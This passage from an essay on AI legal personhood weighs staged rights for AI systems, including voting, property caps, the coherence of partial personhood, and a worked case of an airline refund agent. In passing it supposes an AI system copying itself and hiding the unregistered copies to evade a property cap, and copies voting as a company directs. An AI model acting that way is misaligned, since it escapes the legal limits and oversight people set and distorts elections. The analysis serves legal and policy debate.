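Schwitzgebel considers giving 15% of a vote to a system with a 15% chance of being a person. About 293,000 copies could then match the roughly 44,000 people who vote in an average British constituency. Discounting the votes makes an election more expensive to buy, but perhaps not by much, since each copy needs to run only long enough to cast its ballot. The system would not need political aims of its own, because a company that controlled the copies could direct their votes. Alexander and colleagues warn that letting corporations vote would similarly give the people in charge of them several votes each.

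Limits on property have a similar weakness. If each system could own up to $500,000, 2,000 copies could own a billion dollars. A cap would have to cover all the copies together, and then someone must decide what counts as a copy. Alexander and colleagues ask which running instance of a model would hold its rights, whether a retrained model is still the same person, and whose debts survive when developers merge two systems. Rules for a register could settle these questions for owners who obeyed the law, but a system that copied itself to get around the cap would presumably not register the copies.

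Supporters of staging can reply that these are reasons to withhold the vote and restrict property, which staging allows. But power in one domain can bring power in another. American corporations can't vote, but the US Supreme Court held in 2010 that their political speech has constitutional protection, so they can spend money to influence voters. An AI system with an income and a right to speak could do the same. Lawmakers who withheld the vote from AI systems to keep other people safe would also have to consider campaign spending.

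### Whether partial personhood is incoherent

Alexander and colleagues object to staging on principle. In their view, the law recognises two kinds of person. Lawmakers create corporations for convenience, choose their rights and can dissolve them. Human beings have basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, because of what they are, so no legislature may simply withdraw those rights. A hybrid of the two would treat the AI system as the holder of rights, as with a human, but let lawmakers choose those rights and take them back, as with a corporation. They think this mixes two legal structures that exist for different reasons.

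A supporter of hybrids might compare personhood to a knighthood, which a monarch can confer or remove. The paper argues in reply that only someone who is already a person can take on a role like that. On its account, a legislature that declares a river a person is really appointing people to act for the river. The paper also rejects starting an AI system on corporate rights and upgrading it later, because a corporation can't turn into a human being. It favours keeping today's systems as objects and, tentatively, giving a few advanced future systems the kind of personhood human beings have, with basic rights from the start.

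Alexander and colleagues support this with history. Roman slaves could do business for their masters, but under early Roman law nobody could sue a slave, which caused problems for masters who wanted to be less involved in running their own affairs. Canadian women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as persons qualified to sit in the Senate until a court ruling in 1929. In a footnote, Alexander and colleagues add children to the groups whose confused status later law has corrected.

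The law still treats the same person as competent for some purposes and not for others. A 16-year-old in England can consent to surgery but not rent a flat, and an emancipated minor in California is an adult for twenty purposes and a child for others. These arrangements are untidy, but they have lasted for generations, and most complaints about them concern particular ages. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say in a rival paper that every legal system still has some human persons with fewer rights than others. Alexander and colleagues quote this and reply that other rights may vary from country to country, but that every human has the fundamental ones, including the rights to life and not to be tortured.

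Their reply explains why children are a weaker precedent for AI than they first appear. A baby is a full legal person from birth, and the law then extends her legal capacity in stages. Childhood therefore shows that someone with secure basic rights can gain powers one at a time without confusing the courts, but not that an entity without basic rights can. A better precedent for that is the unborn child, who can inherit under German law, although the inheritance depends on a live birth, after which the child is a person like any other.

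The historical cases are also weaker evidence than Alexander and colleagues suggest. Slavery was wrong mainly because it was cruel, and a law that consistently treated slaves as objects in every respect would have been worse than an inconsistent one. They mention themselves that Rome's struggle to reconcile slaves' rights and duties may have contributed to abolition. Canadian women were surely better off when they could vote but not sit in the Senate than when they could do neither.

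Leibo and colleagues reject the distinction between the two kinds of person, which they trace to an outdated search for essences. They take their method from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how farmers shared irrigation systems instead of asking whether private or state ownership was better in theory. They quote a maxim named after her: "A resource arrangement that works in practice can work in theory." On this approach, courts should try partial personhood and judge it by how well it works.

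Alexander and colleagues make a better argument than incoherence when they argue that lawmakers can take back a right they gave for convenience. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property so that the systems gain more from peace than from conflict, and a system that expected to lose its property at the next election would have less reason to keep the peace. But a legislature that could never take back a power would be stuck with its mistakes. A compromise would make protections hard to repeal, because a mistaken protection usually does little harm, and leave powers revocable. That would satisfy someone worried about suffering better than someone who wants a bargain with a powerful system.

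### One system, three domains

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The agent writes as well as a good clerk and keeps a record of each case for months. At busy times, 2,000 copies run at once. It wrongly refuses about one refund in a hundred. Some passengers spend hours abusing it, and nobody knows whether it can be harmed. The table applies the five reasons for legal ages to this agent.

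**Should the airline's agent have the right?**

| Reason | Ending an abusive exchange | Holding money and making contracts | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes, if it recognises abuse reliably | Yes for refunds, doubtful beyond them | It may know enough, but its views may be its developer's |
| Protecting the holder | Yes, if it can be harmed | Mixed | Little to gain |
| Other people's safety | Yes, unless the passenger is in danger | Only with enough money behind it and a limit covering all copies | No |
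| Burdens already borne | Yes, it takes the abuse | Yes, if it must pay for its mistakes | Yes, since laws decide whether it keeps running |
| Single adult status | Only as part of a minor's shelter | No | No |

The reasons come closest to supporting the same answer on whether an agent may end an abusive exchange. Even Silbaugh's version of a single status could allow this, because ending the exchange is more like the protection minors have than like an adult power. But the law would then have to treat the agent as a kind of minor. As long as the agent is property, the airline can let it hang up but has no legal duty to it.

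A liberty to leave an abusive conversation helps only a system that can recognise abuse and act on it. If a simpler agent could be harmed but could not tell an insult from a complaint, it would need a protection instead, such as a duty on the airline to block abusive passengers. The liberty also needs an exception for other people's safety, because a swearing passenger may be stranded with a sick child, and the agent has to be competent enough to apply that exception.

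The reasons differ more sharply on whether the agent should own money. The argument from burdens favours it, because a court can't collect damages from an agent that owns nothing. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year, averaging $300 each. If it wrongly refuses one in a hundred, passengers lose $300,000. If the airline had given the agent $50,000 and had no further liability, passengers would recover a sixth of their money. The safety argument therefore requires either much more money in the agent's account or that the airline stay liable, as an employer is for its staff. If the airline is liable, passengers gain nothing from the agent having its own account.

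Protecting the agent is a reason both for and against letting it own money and make contracts. Having its own money could make it less dependent on the airline, but if it could make contracts, someone could trick it out of that money. The law protects a teenager from this by letting her cancel the contract, but a hotel that feared cancellation would refuse the agent's bookings for stranded passengers. The most defensible result may be to let the agent agree refunds and bookings up to a fixed amount, and to hold the airline to them. This is close to the power a human clerk has now, and it gives the agent no property.

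On voting, the argument from burdens is the most generous to the agent but also the least convincing. A legislature could order the agent's deletion, so by the reasoning behind "old enough to fight, old enough to vote", the agent should have a vote. But the same reasoning would give dogs the vote, since legislatures ban some breeds.

Competence is less of an obstacle than people might expect, because the agent could probably describe each party's tax policy more accurately than most voters. It might also pass the test that Wagner and his co-authors applied to Austrian teenagers, which was whether they picked a party that matched their stated views. But that test assumes that the views are the voter's own, and the agent's developer could have trained it to favour lower airport taxes and then to pick the party that promised them.

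Protecting other people is a weak reason to deny 16-year-olds the vote, but it is a nearly decisive reason to deny it to the agent, because all 2,000 copies could vote. Registering only one voter for each family of copies would remove much of that objection, but it would still be unclear whose opinion the ballot expressed. Parents often fail to influence a child's politics over 16 years, whereas a developer could retrain the agent the week before polling day.
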